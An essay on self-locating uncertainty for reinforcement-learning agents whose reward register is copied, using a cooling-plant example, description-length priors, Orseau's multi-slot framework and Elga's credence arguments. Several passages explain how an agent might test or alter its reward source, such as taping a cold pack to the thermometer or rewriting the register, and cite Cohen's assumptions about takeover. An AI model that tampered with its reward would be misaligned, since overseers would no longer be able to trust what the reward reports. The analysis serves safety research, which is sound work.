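# Self-locating uncertainty when an agent's reward register exists in many physical copies

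## The reward register and what copying it makes ambiguous

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, takes actions, receives observations of its surroundings, and learns from a numerical reward it receives at each step. Its designers want it to make this reward as large as possible over time. In the textbook mathematics, the state of the world s directly determines the reward R(s). But a real robot's reward always comes from a program running on a computer somewhere in the robot's environment, as Everitt and Hutter (2019) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. That program stores the reward in a memory location, called the reward register, and the agent reads it from there.

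A person who wakes in one of two identical rooms can have a full plan of the building and still not know which room she is in. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty, because she knows what the world is like but not where she is in it. Words such as "my" and "here" are indexical, meaning that their reference depends on who uses them, where and when. An agent with a reward register may come to believe that it is rewarded for the number in its register. If the agent and its register are copied, "its register" could mean either one.

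### One plant, two beliefs

Suppose a company puts a learning agent in charge of the cooling plant for a hall of servers. The agent opens valves and sets compressor speeds, and it observes pressures, flows and a camera image of the hall. It receives a reward of 1 for each minute in which the hall stays below 25 °C, and 0 otherwise. A wall thermometer measures the air temperature. A small separate computer, the controller, compares the reading with 25 °C and writes a 1 or a 0 into the register, which the agent reads once a minute.

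After a year of this the agent could hold either of two beliefs about its reward. On the world-state hypothesis, reward depends on the condition that the number was meant to report: it is 1 when the hall is below 25 °C. On the signal hypothesis, reward is whatever number appears in the register, however it got there. (There are candidates in between, such as the thermometer's reading or the voltage on the controller's output wire.)

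The agent cannot work out from its ordinary records which belief is right. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, analyse an idealised agent whose observations inform it about its goal, and find that it "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". If h is the truth about the plant's hall in a given minute (1 if cool, 0 if not) and m is the number in the register, then h equals m in every minute as long as the equipment works, so both hypotheses predict every past reward correctly. Each new minute changes the agent's confidence in both by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays at its initial value however long the plant runs normally.

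In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes an experiment that would distinguish two beliefs about an agent's reward. A box displays a number for how good the world is, a camera reads the display, and a computer passes the number to the agent as its reward. Cohen calls the belief that reward equals the number on the box the distal model, and the belief that reward equals the number the camera sees the proximal model. If a sheet of paper with a different number on it is held between the box and the camera, the agent receives the number on the paper, which shows that the distal model is false.

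For the cooling plant, the equivalent is a cold pack taped to the thermometer on a day when the hall is hot. Then h is 0 and m is 1, and the agent receives 1, which refutes the world-state hypothesis. This result was all but guaranteed, because the agent's program takes as reward whatever it reads from the register. For the same reason, no observation can refute the signal hypothesis. The cold pack does not rule out the in-between candidates, and to do that the agent would have to change the register itself. Everitt and Hutter imagine a system-administration agent that does so. While inspecting a suspicious process, it finds a variable in memory that tracks its own reward almost perfectly, and learns that it can change that variable.

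### What the argument assumes

Cohen went through six assumptions in the interview. Four are enough to get the agent to run the test and adopt something like the signal hypothesis. The first is that an agent above a certain level of competence forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would. The second is that it plans rationally under uncertainty and so understands the value of information; Cohen expects this by default, although he has designed an agent that lacks the property. The third is that its prior, the weights it gives to hypotheses before any data, does not make the distal model vastly more plausible than the proximal one. The fourth is that the agent loses little by experimenting compared with what it stands to gain, which is false for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards. The other two assumptions, that some available course of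 action would let the agent take over the world and that an advanced agent beats a weaker opponent in any winnable game, bear on how dangerous the belief is.

The assumption about the prior matters most here, and Cohen is clear that it holds for some agents and fails for others. His example of failure is a chess program. "I get reward when I win at chess" is a far simpler thought than "I am on planet Earth, a computer is simulating a chess game, and I get reward when that computer scores the game in my favour", so a rational planner would not use even one move to test the second. But an agent that already has to understand computers, cameras and wiring to do its job can express the proximal model with little added complexity. The cooling-plant agent is of this kind, since it works with sensors and servers.

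An interviewer asked whether designers could block the proximal model by showing the agent false numbers during training and marking them as not counting. Cohen replied that the agent could keep the model by adding an exception, so that reward is the number the camera records unless someone has pressed the button that marks a false reading. This exception makes the model a little more complex. He thought that enough measures of this kind might make the model too complex for the agent ever to consider, but left open whether that is a reasonable approach. Copying the register might also make the model more complex, even if nobody intends it to.

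Some critics argue that training selects programs that score well, and that such a program need not represent the score or care about it. Cohen replies that an agent that must learn its task while acting has to treat some observation as evidence about its goal, and that the agent can interfere with the physical source of that observation. He more or less agrees with the critics about programs with one narrow, fixed task. In his terms, a program that "just wants to win at chess" has an enormous bias towards the distal model. The question about copies therefore arises only for agents that keep learning what they are rewarded for.

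### Description length, AIXI and the bridge rule

If the data don't change the ratio between the two hypotheses' probabilities, the prior determines how much weight the signal hypothesis gets before the agent tests it. The usual formal prior is based on description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that expresses a hypothesis. A hypothesis of length L gets a weight of 2^(-L), so each extra bit halves the weight. Solomonoff induction is the general theory of learning with such a prior. Rob Bensinger, who wrote a series of posts on induction for physical agents, describes it as uncomputable but theoretically fruitful. Marcus Hutter's AIXI extends Solomonoff induction to decisions. It is an idealised agent that weights every computable environment by description length and picks the actions with the highest expected reward.

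Suppose, using invented numbers for the plant, that the world-state hypothesis takes 500 bits and the signal hypothesis takes 503. The three-bit gap gives odds of 2^3, or 8 to 1, in favour of the world state, which is about 89% against 11% if these are the only candidates. The odds are still 8 to 1 after a year of normal running, but they drop to zero after one minute with the cold pack.

Would the agent bother with the cold pack? Cohen's example of an agent that should not is one that thinks one hypothesis a billion times likelier than the other and cares only about its next five rewards. A billion to one is a gap of about 30 bits. For the plant, suppose the test costs one unit of reward, and suppose that learning the signal hypothesis is true would bring at most one extra unit in every minute of the coming year, or 525,600 units. The test then pays if the agent gives the signal hypothesis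 a probability above roughly 1 in 525,600, which is very nearly 2^(-19). A gap of three bits is nowhere near enough to put the agent off, and nor is a gap of ten. A gap of 25 bits would be, though only for an agent that looks a year ahead, because each doubling of the period it cares about buys back one bit. (Lengths also depend on the programming language, so very small gaps mean little in any case.)

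A physical agent needs a bridge rule, the part of a hypothesis that says which physical events produce the agent's observations and reward. AIXI has no such rule. Its environments are programs that take in an action and return an observation and a reward over a fixed channel, with the agent itself outside. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of their own world, calls such models dualistic. A machine in a plant room has no such channel. The physical description in its hypothesis covers air, valves, wires and charges in memory cells, but doesn't identify which of these produce the machine's observations and reward.

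Both hypotheses about the cooling plant can share the same physics and differ only in the bridge rule. One has "reward is 1 when the air in that hall is below 25 °C", and the other has "reward is the number in that register". The pointer is the part of a bridge rule that singles out one machine or register among several, as the word "that" does here. It is unsettled how much to penalize bridge rules for complexity. In his post *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger warns that permanently separating physical hypotheses from bridge hypotheses is risky, partly because the designer might set the wrong complexity penalty for one kind relative to the other. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel later approached the same problem with infra-Bayesian physicalism, a framework Kosoy explains in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022).

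### Four kinds of duplication

With one machine and one hall, "that register" and "that hall" are equally clear. *Embedded Agency* notes that an environment much larger than the agent may contain other copies of it, and that these "destroy any well-defined i/o channels". Software is routinely copied, and the plant's machine could plausibly acquire copies in four ways.

| Kind of duplication | In the cooling plant | Registers | Halls |
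|---|---|---|---|
| Identical hardware on one feed | A second machine runs the same program from the same sensors, ready to take over | Two, both in use | One |
| Backups | Each night the operator saves the machine's whole memory to disk | One in use, the rest stored | One |
| Simulations | Engineers run the program against a computer model of the plant | One in the plant, others inside the simulating computer | One of air, others computed |
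| Parallel instances | The company installs the same program at forty sites | Forty | Forty |

The clearest case is identical hardware on one feed. The world-state hypothesis is unchanged because there is still one hall. The signal hypothesis now has two versions, "reward is the number in register A" and "reward is the number in register B", and the record fits both equally well because the controller writes the same number to both registers. This is Cohen's problem again, now within the signal hypothesis. A technician can separate the two versions by setting A to 1 and B to 0, but the programs then reach different conclusions. The program on machine A receives 1 and rejects the B version, while the program on machine B receives 0 and rejects the A version. Both are right, whereas the cold pack gave everyone the same answer.

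It is doubtful whether a backup counts as a second register, since it holds the number from the moment of saving and no running program reads it. The ambiguity arises when the operator restores the file. If the first machine is still running, two registers are then in use. If it has failed, only one register is in use at any time, but the restored program cannot tell from memory alone how long it was off.

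Simulations may be a bigger problem for the world-state hypothesis than for the signal hypothesis. A number in a simulated register is still a number in some computer's memory, which is all the signal hypothesis requires. But a simulated hall contains no cold air, so the world-state hypothesis needs to specify whether a computed temperature counts. An agent that cannot tell whether it is in the plant or in the model also does not know which kind of hall its actions affect.

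With forty sites, both hypotheses need a pointer to a particular site, because "the hall" is now as ambiguous as "the register". The copies may well add as much to one hypothesis as to the other, which would leave the gap between them unchanged. The instances also diverge almost immediately, because no two halls have the same weather or load.

Two questions remain about signal-based beliefs. The first is how many more bits copying adds to the signal hypothesis than to the world-state hypothesis, and the second is how stable the beliefs are. On the plant's invented figures, a few extra bits would make no practical difference, but a few dozen would. The signal hypothesis may need no extra bits, because the bridge rule already has to specify which machine's camera picture the agent sees, and a pointer to that machine may also pick out the register.

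Stability concerns divergence, the moment from which copies receive different observations or rewards. Suppose the operator tells the agent that at noon a second machine will start up from an exact copy of the first, and that afterwards one register will show 1 every minute and the other 0, whatever the hall does. At 11:59 the agent can know every physical fact about the coming afternoon and still have no single number to expect under the signal hypothesis. To plan past noon, it needs a rule for which copy's numbers count as its own, and "reward is whatever appears in my register" does not provide one. This is a small instance of the problem of indexical knowledge, which one participant in the discussion under *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* said did not yet seem to be solved.

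## What it costs to single out one register among copies

Counting the bits that copying adds requires a code that describes the world separately from the pointer. Hutter (2009) proposes one for theories in physics in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*. He defines a complete theory as a pair of programs, q and s. The program q runs on a universal computer U and prints the whole history of a universe as a string u, so U(q) = u. The program s reads u and prints o, the stream of bits that one observer receives, so U(s, u) = o. Hutter models the observer as a video camera, which may sit on a robot. Among all pairs whose output agrees with the observations so far, he selects the one with the smallest Length(q) + Length(s). This is a two-part code, in which s contains the pointer and the rest of the bridge rule.

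Hutter counts s as well as q, which is the physics, because otherwise some very short programs would beat every serious theory. Suppose the whole numbers are written in binary (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on) as one endless string. A program of a few lines prints it, and every finite string of bits occurs in it somewhere, including a complete record of our universe. The program predicts nothing until someone adds the position at which our universe's record begins, and giving that position amounts to writing out the record itself. The same string contains the cooling plant's year of 525,600 rewards, followed in different places by every possible continuation. In *Observer localization in multiverse theories*, Hutter (2011) claims that including the observer's location is both necessary and sufficient to keep out such "theories of nothing".

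The charge for an ordinary observer is small. Hutter puts the number of stars that have ever existed at roughly 3 × 10^22, so an index for the Sun takes about 75 bits. Choosing Earth from eight planets takes another 3, and choosing one person from 7 billion takes 33, which makes 111 bits in all. For comparison, he guesses that a program for present-day physics would need about 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, and that the shortest one might be a tenth of that. (The 500 and 503 bits invented for the cooling plant are far too few to contain any physics, but the odds depend only on the three-bit difference.)

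A theory that needs a longer pointer can still have a shorter total description. A Sun-centred model of the planets needs extra code in s to convert its positions into what an astronomer on Earth sees, but it ranks higher under Hutter's rule if it shortens q by more than it lengthens s. Similarly, a world with a factory that makes a thousand identical machines may take fewer bits to describe than a world with one machine and no factory, even after adding the bits that pick out one of the thousand.

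### One pointer or all of them

This calculation applies Hutter's code to reward registers, a case his paper doesn't consider. Suppose the company runs 1,024 identical machines on one feed, each with its own reward register. Let a hypothesis of L bits specify everything except which machine is the agent's. Since 1,024 is 2^10, a label that treats all the machines alike needs 10 bits. The completed hypothesis has length L + 10 and weight 2^(-(L+10)), which is 1/1,024 of 2^(-L).

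But there are 1,024 ways to complete it, and while the machines share a feed, all of them predict the same stream. Their combined weight is

1,024 × 2^(-(L+10)) = 2^(-L).

Copying the register therefore carries no penalty for a learner that sums over every program consistent with its data. Hutter's defence of Ockham's razor justifies adding the programs' weights. He treats all programs up to some very large length as equally likely. Unread bits after the end of a short program don't change what it prints, so a program of length l accounts for a share of about 2^(-l) of all the long ones. The probability of a stream is the total share of the programs that print it, and each of the 1,024 labelled programs contributes its own share.

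After the machines diverge, they no longer all receive the same data. If m of them still match what the agent has seen, their total weight is m × 2^(-(L+10)), and the loss compared with 2^(-L) is log2(1,024/m) bits. The loss is one bit when 512 machines match, five bits when 32 match, and the full ten bits when only one matches.

Suppose each program reads a ten-bit serial number from its own hardware, different on every machine. Once the agent has seen its number, m is 1 and ten bits are lost. A hypothesis with only one machine in the world also needs ten bits, because it must specify the same serial number as a brute fact about that machine. The loss is therefore not a penalty on copying, which has moved the bits from q to s.

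A learner that keeps only the single shortest program gets different results. It never adds the 1,024 weights together, so with equal labels it counts the many-machine hypothesis as ten bits longer than a one-machine rival from the start. In practice the deficit could be smaller, because "the first machine" is a shorter label than "machine 617", and the learner will settle on a machine that is easy to name. But that choice can spoil its predictions. Suppose the operator announces that at noon the first machine's register will show 0 and the other 1,023 will show 1. Under the signal hypothesis with equal labels, a summing learner expects a 1 with probability 1,023/1,024, while a learner that has kept only "the first machine" is certain of a 0. (Whether an agent ought to give its copies equal credence is a separate dispute.)

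Hutter acknowledges this weakness, writing that nearly as many programs make totally different predictions as agree with the shortest one, and that this seldom matters in practice but can in theory. His remedy is to keep every consistent theory and weight it by its length. His extension to probabilistic theories provides a second remedy, because it lets s contain an instruction to draw one of the 1,024 machines at random. The code length for such a theory has an extra term, |log2 P(o)|, where P(o) is the probability that the theory gives to the actual observations. Here that probability is m/1,024, so the extra term is log2(1,024/m), the same loss as before. A single program can thus represent the whole ambiguity, with only a few additional bits needed to specify the random draw.

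### Why some copies are cheaper to name

Giving every copy a label of equal length is a simplification. In most real layouts some machines are easier to describe than others, perhaps because they stand at the end of a row or next to a door. The kind of hardware matters too. Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, extends Hutter's idea to copied, uploaded and simulated minds. The program that finds a mind in the history of the universe also has to decode its state from the physical device that holds it, which may take more bits for one kind of device than for another. Leuenberger defines the "substrate dependent factor" of a group of minds on the same kind of device as the average weight of the programs that extract those minds, given the universe.

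His main use for the factor is in correcting the simulation argument of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which compares the number of simulated people with the number of real ones. In Leuenberger's version the odds of being simulated are

(|S| / |R|) × (sdf(S) / sdf(R)),

where |S| and |R| are the numbers of simulated and real minds and sdf is the substrate dependent factor. Suppose there is one machine in the real plant and 1,000 simulated copies of it, and that each simulated copy takes 12 more bits to extract because the program must first decode the simulating computer. The odds are then 1,000/4,096, or about 0.24 to 1, which is a probability of roughly 20% of being simulated. A simple head count gives 99.9%. The 12 bits are invented, and Leuenberger supplies no real figure. He says that estimating such quantities would need a new direction of research.

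The idea of weighting observers by the length of the programs that find them is older than Leuenberger's paper and is usually called UDASSA, short for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption". The universal distribution gives a string of bits the probability that a universal computer prints it when running a random program. Under the absolute self-selection assumption, you should regard your present moment of experience as a random draw from all such moments. UDASSA uses the universal distribution to set the odds of that draw. *UDASSA*, a wiki page on the idea's history, credits Wei Dai with first proposing it on a mailing list about theories in which everything exists, and suggests that the AI researcher Paul Christiano reinvented it in 2011.

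The cryptographer Hal Finney (2005) stated UDASSA compactly in *UD + ASSA*, a post to the same list. He presents the universal distribution as an account of what exists and the self-selection assumption as, roughly, an account of what we can know. In his *Summary of UDASSA*, he adds that he suspects most of the weight of observers like us comes from programs with two parts, one that creates a universe and one that selects the observer. Informally, this is the same construction as Hutter's q and s.

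Finney also concludes that "copies count", meaning that making more copies of something, even exact ones, increases its weight. In the cooling plant, however, 1,024 machines had the same total weight as one. The results differ because they use different kinds of label. A ten-bit label is a position in a list of the company's machines, so each machine's share of the weight shrinks as the list grows. An address in space and time, which Hutter mentions as an alternative to sorted lists, has the same length however many copies there are. A 60-bit address gives one machine a weight of 2^(-60), so 1,024 machines together get 2^(-50).

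The universal distribution includes both kinds of program, so the larger total dominates. Suppose that describing the company's list takes 40 bits. The listed machines then have a combined weight of 2^(-40) whether there are ten of them or ten thousand, and addresses contribute more only beyond 2^20 machines, or about a million. (Addresses also favour bulky objects. A memory cell of twice the size covers twice as many of them and gains a bit, though a pointer that finds a machine once and then tracks it through time largely avoids this.)

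The wiki page quotes Dai, one of UDASSA's inventors, as having given it up in favour of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy for all its possible situations at once. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, calls UDASSA flawed but useful as a stepping stone, and worries that an AI built on it could never accept evidence of anything non-computable. The bit counts for the plant do not depend on UDASSA's account of what exists, only on a prior that halves with every bit.

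### Does copying make the signal hypothesis longer?

With one hall and 1,024 registers, singling out "that register" does not necessarily take ten more bits than singling out "that hall". If it did, buying more machines would protect the plant, because the odds in favour of the world-state hypothesis would rise from 8 to 1 with one machine to 8,192 to 1 with 1,024.

The problem with this argument is that a hypothesis must predict everything the agent observes, and rewards are only a small part of that. The agent receives camera images and pressure readings at one particular machine, so the world-state hypothesis needs a pointer to that machine too, even if there is only one hall. Once the pointer identifies the machine, identifying "its reward register" requires no further choice among copies. The signal hypothesis already included the information needed to locate the register inside the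 machine when there was only one machine.

Let W be the number of machines for which the world-state hypothesis matches everything the agent has observed and received so far, and let S be the number for the signal hypothesis. With equal labels and a summing learner, the two hypotheses have lost log2(1,024/W) and log2(1,024/S) bits, respectively. Copying has therefore put the signal hypothesis a further log2(W/S) bits behind the world-state hypothesis.

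**One hall, many registers.** While all the registers hold the same number, both W and S are 1,024, and the extra cost is zero.

Copying the register affects the gap between the two hypotheses if the copies differ while the other observations stay the same. Suppose a technician overwrites 512 of the 1,024 registers with a 0 during a minute when the hall is cool and the correct number is 1, and both hypotheses include this fact in their description of the world. An agent that receives a 1 can rule out 512 of the pointers under the signal hypothesis and none under the world-state hypothesis, so the gap widens by one bit. If the technician had overwritten all but one register, the gap would widen by ten bits for the agent at the remaining machine. That is reasonable, because under the signal hypothesis the agent had only one chance in 1,024 of receiving the correct number. But any agent that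 receives a 0 can rule out the world-state hypothesis. Copying therefore puts the signal hypothesis at a further disadvantage only at the machines where the number stays correct.

The original argument could be saved, at least for this layout, if the world-state hypothesis took the agent's observations from the shared cable before it branches to the separate machines. The hypothesis would then need no pointer to a machine. For a learner that keeps one program and uses equal labels, the signal hypothesis would be ten bits longer than the world-state hypothesis. For a summing learner, there would still be no difference until the registers diverged.

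However, the cable version works only if the agent observes nothing about its own machine. Leuenberger replaces Hutter's stream of nerve signals with the state of the whole brain, because damage to the visual cortex changes what someone experiences even if the signal from the eyes is the same. Similarly, a machine's records contain data that didn't come through the shared cable, such as its own clock readings and memory errors, and predicting these requires a pointer to the machine. If the bridge rule extracts the machine's whole memory, that already includes the register.

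**One hall per register.** Now the company has 1,024 sites, each with one hall and one machine. The same ten-bit label identifies both a machine's register and the hall its sensors measure. The sites soon diverge, and after a few weeks perhaps only one of them fits the agent's record. Both hypotheses have then lost ten bits, so the gap between them is still three bits. The world-state hypothesis has to trace a path from the machine through the thermometer to the air, but it already had to do that with a single plant.

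Copying can produce a lasting penalty if the observations and the reward arrive in different places. Suppose the company keeps all the reward registers at head office, in a rack of 1,024 computers that it assigned to the sites in no particular order. Each site's program reads its reward over the network. A pointer to a site's machine is enough to locate the sensors, and so the hall, but not the computer in the rack that holds the site's reward register. Identifying that computer takes another ten bits.

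Before the sites diverge, all 1,048,576 pairings of a site with a register fit the data, and summing over them restores the original weight. Once the sites diverge enough that only one site and one register match the record, the world-state hypothesis has lost 10 bits and the signal hypothesis has lost 20.

But there is often a shorter description. The world program already contains the network, so the pointer can be "the register from which this machine reads its reward". If the instruction to follow the connection takes c bits, the signal hypothesis needs at most c or ten extra bits, whichever is smaller. The instruction stays at c bits however many machines there are, whereas the separate label would grow to 20 bits with a million sites.

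| Layout | Pointer that both hypotheses need | Further choice to find the register | Extra cost of the signal hypothesis from copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hall, 1,024 registers | 10 bits | None | 0 bits; log2(W/S) if the registers come to differ |
| 1,024 halls, each with its own register | 10 bits | None | 0 bits |
| Reward registers on separate machines | 10 bits | 10 bits for an unrelated label, or c bits to follow the wire | At most the smaller of 10 and c |

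Even the full ten bits would not stop the agent from testing its beliefs with a cold pack. Adding them to the original three leaves the signal hypothesis with a probability of about 1 in 8,000, still far above the plant's break-even point of 1 in 525,600. To lower the probability that far, the company would need at least 65,536 sites, all with reward connections too tangled for a short program to trace.

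### Ten bits and the choice of reference machine

All these lengths depend on the reference machine, the universal Turing machine that runs the programs. Switching to another machine can change a hypothesis's length by up to the length of a translator between the two, and a translator can easily be far longer than ten bits. The critic can therefore object that a ten-bit difference might reflect only the choice of machine.

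Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that this problem is worse for agents than for pure predictors. Changing the reference machine changes the number of errors Solomonoff induction makes by at most a constant, but no such guarantee is possible for AIXI. For any computable policy, such as running the cooling plant as usual and never touching the thermometer, they construct a "dogmatic prior" that puts a large weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. An agent that never deviates never learns that deviating wouldn't have this effect. It will deviate only if it expects the policy to earn less than some small amount ε, where the maximum possible total reward is 1.

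The bias needed for this can be very small. Leike and Hutter calculate that running ordinary programs on the rigged machine takes at most log2(1/ε) extra bits, rounded up, which is ten bits if ε is 1/1,024. A bias of that size could keep AIXI from ever reaching for the cold pack, provided it expected more than about a thousandth of the maximum reward from carrying on as usual. Running the rigged machine on an ordinary one can take many more extra bits, because the translator has to contain the policy.

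Nobody has found a principled way to exclude such machines. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to assign probabilities to universal machines based on how short a program they need to simulate one another. He looked for a distribution that this process would leave unchanged, but none exists. One could also require short translators to and from some standard machine, but then the result depends on which machine is chosen as the standard.

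Data from normal running never shift the odds between the two beliefs about reward, so even a large amount of it won't outweigh a fixed bias toward one of them. The bias lasts as long as the agent leaves the thermometer alone. Leike and Hutter note that an extra drive to explore reduces the problem, and an agent with one might well try the cold pack regardless of its reference machine. They also warn that the best-known agent of this type must take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

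Still, the objection undermines some of the bit counts more than others. In a prefix-free code (one in which no label is the beginning of another), a label of n bits has weight 2^(-n), and the weights add up to at most 1 on any machine. A reference machine can therefore give register 617 a short label, but it can give labels of five bits or fewer to at most 32 of the 1,024 registers.

The zero in the table for one hall per register is also fairly robust to the choice of reference machine. The label for the site appears in both hypotheses, so its length cancels in the comparison. The same holds for one hall with many registers while the registers agree, as long as both hypotheses need a pointer to a machine. A contrived reference machine could make the description of "its reward register" extremely long, but it would be just as long with one copy as with 1,024.

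The positive penalty in the head-office layout is much less secure. The length of a register's label grows with the logarithm of the number of copies, while a translator has a fixed length, so enough copies would outweigh the choice of reference machine. For a 100-bit translator, that takes about 2^100 copies. With any number of copies a company could install, an unlucky choice of reference machine could cancel the penalty or make it many times larger.

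## How an agent estimates which copy it is

Suppose the cooling plant's operator starts a second machine at noon from an exact copy of the first. Both machines receive the same feed, and their registers agree until 12:05, when register 1 stays at 1 and register 2 changes to 0. The agent knows this schedule in advance. At 12:03, two programs with identical memories are running, and neither can tell which machine it is on. Under the signal hypothesis, each program's rewards after 12:05 depend on which machine it is on, so it needs a probability for each machine.

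AIXI can't represent this situation because it is a single agent on a single channel. *The Multi-slot Framework* (Orseau, 2014) extends AIXI to agents that the environment can copy, move and delete.

### The multi-slot framework

A slot in this framework is a numbered place that holds one agent's program and memory. Orseau suggests thinking of slots as computers or robot bodies. A slot can also be empty, and he assumes that at the start only slot 1 has an agent in it. Time then advances in steps, each with three stages:

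1. Every agent produces an action and updates its own memory.
2. The environment chooses which slots to copy to which, and makes all the copies at once.
3. The environment sends an observation to every occupied slot, and each agent extracts its reward from its observation.

The copy set of slot i is the set of slots that receive the contents of slot i at stage 2. Staying in place counts as a copy, so the copy set of slot 1 is {1} in an ordinary minute at the plant and {1, 2} at noon. A copy set of {2} would mean that the agent had moved to the second machine, and an empty one would mean that the environment had deleted the agent. No slot can receive contents from two slots at once, so every agent has a single line of ancestors, though it may have many descendants.

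An agent remembers its own actions and observations, which together form its history. It has no direct access to its slot number, the copy sets or the actions of other agents. It can learn its slot number only if the environment includes the number in an observation, as when a program reads a serial number from its hardware.

Orseau also assumes that the copies do not interact. What happens to an agent may depend on its own history, its latest action and the slot numbers involved, but not on anything another agent does. He assumes this because the interaction of several universal agents such as AIXI is an open problem. Plants at separate sites satisfy the assumption. Two machines in one hall satisfy it only while neither one's actions change what the other observes, so the example assumes that the valves run on a fixed schedule that afternoon.

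### The probability of being in slot i

Let ν be the environment, h the history that the agent remembers, and h^i the history of the agent in slot i. Orseau defines the probability of being in slot i as

P_i(h) = ν(h^i = h) / Σ_j ν(h^j = h),

where ν(h^i = h) is the probability that slot i contains an agent with history h, and the sum runs over all slots. In a deterministic environment every term is 0 or 1. Each agent with history h then gets the same probability, which is one divided by the number of such agents.

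At 11:59 the plant has one agent, so P_1 = 1. From noon until 12:05 both slots contain the same history, so P_1 = P_2 = 1/2. At 12:05 the program that receives a 1 computes P_1 = 1/(1 + 0) = 1, and the program that receives a 0 computes P_2 = 1. With 1,024 machines, each slot would have a probability of 1/1,024 before divergence. Once only m slots contained histories that matched the agent's own, each of them would have a probability of 1/m.

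The registers can also diverge gradually. Suppose register 2 has a fault that gives it a 10% chance of showing 0 in any minute, while register 1 always shows 1. After n minutes of receiving 1, the agent's probability of being on machine 1 is 1/(1 + 0.9^n), which is 74% after ten minutes and 96% after thirty.

If the registers differ from noon onwards, the agent is never uncertain about its slot. Copying and observation happen in the same step, so each program learns where it is from its first reward after copying. The slot formula doesn't help the agent at 11:59, which knows it is in slot 1 but has no rule for deciding which copies' future rewards to count as its own.

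### An environment that no observation can refute

The formula assumes that the agent knows its environment and is unsure only of its place in it. A learning agent is unsure of both, and copying can then prevent the evidence from ruling out a bad hypothesis. Orseau constructs an extreme case, which he calls the universal environment, where every observation is 0 or 1. At step t, the environment copies the agent in each occupied slot i to slots i and 2^(t−1) + i. The agent in slot i then observes 0, and the agent in slot 2^(t−1) + i observes 1. After t steps, there are 2^t agents.

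Let q be any deterministic environment for a single agent, which means a rule that returns a 0 or a 1 for every sequence of actions. Orseau proves that after any number of steps, exactly one slot in the universal environment contains an agent whose history agrees with q. The proof is by induction:

- Before the first step there is one agent with an empty history, and an empty history agrees with every q.
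- Suppose exactly one slot agrees with q after t − 1 steps. The agent there takes its next action, to which q would respond with either 0 or 1. The environment makes two copies of this agent and shows 0 to one and 1 to the other, so exactly one of them observes what q would have returned.
- Agents that had already departed from q stay in disagreement, because the earlier observations remain in their histories. Exactly one slot therefore agrees with q after t steps.

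The order of the stages matters here. If observations came before copying, both copies would have the same history and the theorem would fail.

If an agent observes the numbers in the plant's reward register, some slot in the universal environment contains an agent with that record, whatever the numbers are. No observation can therefore rule out the hypothesis "I am somewhere in the universal environment", and Orseau concludes that its probability stays constant.

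Suppose a coin-flip environment, which returns 0 or 1 at random, takes as many bits to describe as the universal environment. Over 20 steps, the coin-flip environment gives the agent's actual record a probability of 2^(−20), or 1 in 1,048,576, so its weight falls by that factor. The universal environment produces the record with certainty, so it keeps its full weight and ends up 20 bits ahead, even though it predicts the next number no better.

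Hutter's rule of counting the pointer removes this advantage. After 20 steps there are 2^20 slots, so labels of equal length take 20 bits each. Only one slot matches the record, and adding its label to the hypothesis multiplies the hypothesis's weight by 2^(−20). The two hypotheses now have equal weight, and each further step halves both weights.

Counting the 20 bits is fair because the slot number encodes the record. An agent that observes 1, 1, 0 moves from slot 1 to slot 2, then to slot 4, and then stays there. Subtracting one from the final slot number gives 3, which is 011 in binary, or the record written backwards. Giving a position in Hutter's endless string of whole numbers likewise means writing out the data.

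Without the charge, the universal environment would be a serious rival to any hypothesis the agent could hold about the plant. If it takes 100 bits to describe, against 503 for the signal hypothesis, it would have a lead of 403 bits that no observation could reduce. With the charge, it falls behind after 404 minutes, counting only the reward as data. A single camera image would contain more than enough bits to erase the lead. Orseau notes that the universal environment does not bias the agent's choice of action, because the same observations follow whatever the agent does. Without the charge, it would still distort the agent's beliefs about what kind of world it is in.

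### Should duplicates get equal credence?

Giving every slot equal probability is an assumption, and the main argument for it comes from philosophy. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), Elga imagines a villain, Dr. Evil, who is on the moon and about to destroy the Earth. He receives a truthful message saying that an exact duplicate of him, in a replica of his base, is reading the same message and will be tortured unless the duplicate surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should consider it exactly as likely that he is the duplicate as that he is the original, and so should surrender.

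Elga's general principle applies to centred worlds, each of which is a possible world together with a particular person and time in it. An agent should give two centred worlds equal credence (degree of belief) if they belong to the same possible world and the two people's situations feel exactly the same from the inside. The principle also covers uncertainty about time. O'Leary, a character Elga borrows, spends the night in the trunk of his car and knows he will wake at 1:00 and again at 2:00, having forgotten the first awakening. When he wakes, he should give each time a credence of one half.

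A restored backup puts the plant's agent in O'Leary's position. If the agent knows the operator will restore tonight's file once, it cannot tell just after the save whether it is in the original run or the restored one. Orseau's formula compares slots at the same step, so it does not cover this case.

Elga argues for equal credence with a coin toss. Researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps, and they also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. The toss has no effect on the duplication. On waking, Al could be in any of four situations: heads and Al, heads and the duplicate, tails and Al, or tails and the duplicate. Elga makes three claims about Al's credences:

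1. His credence in heads is 10%.
2. If he learned that he was Al, it would still be 10%.
3. If he learned only that he was either Al with heads or the duplicate with tails, it would still be 10%.

The second claim implies that "tails and Al" is nine times as likely as "heads and Al". The third implies that "tails and the duplicate" is also nine times as likely as "heads and Al". The two tails cases are therefore equally likely, at 45% each. "Heads and Al" gets 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads and the duplicate", so Al's credence that he is Al is one half.

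The third claim is the controversial one. To defend it, Elga changes the story so that only one person wakes and the other goes into a coma. Al wakes if the coin lands heads, and the duplicate wakes if it lands tails. Whoever wakes knows that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. Elga argues that he has learned nothing new about the toss, since someone was going to wake with these memories either way.

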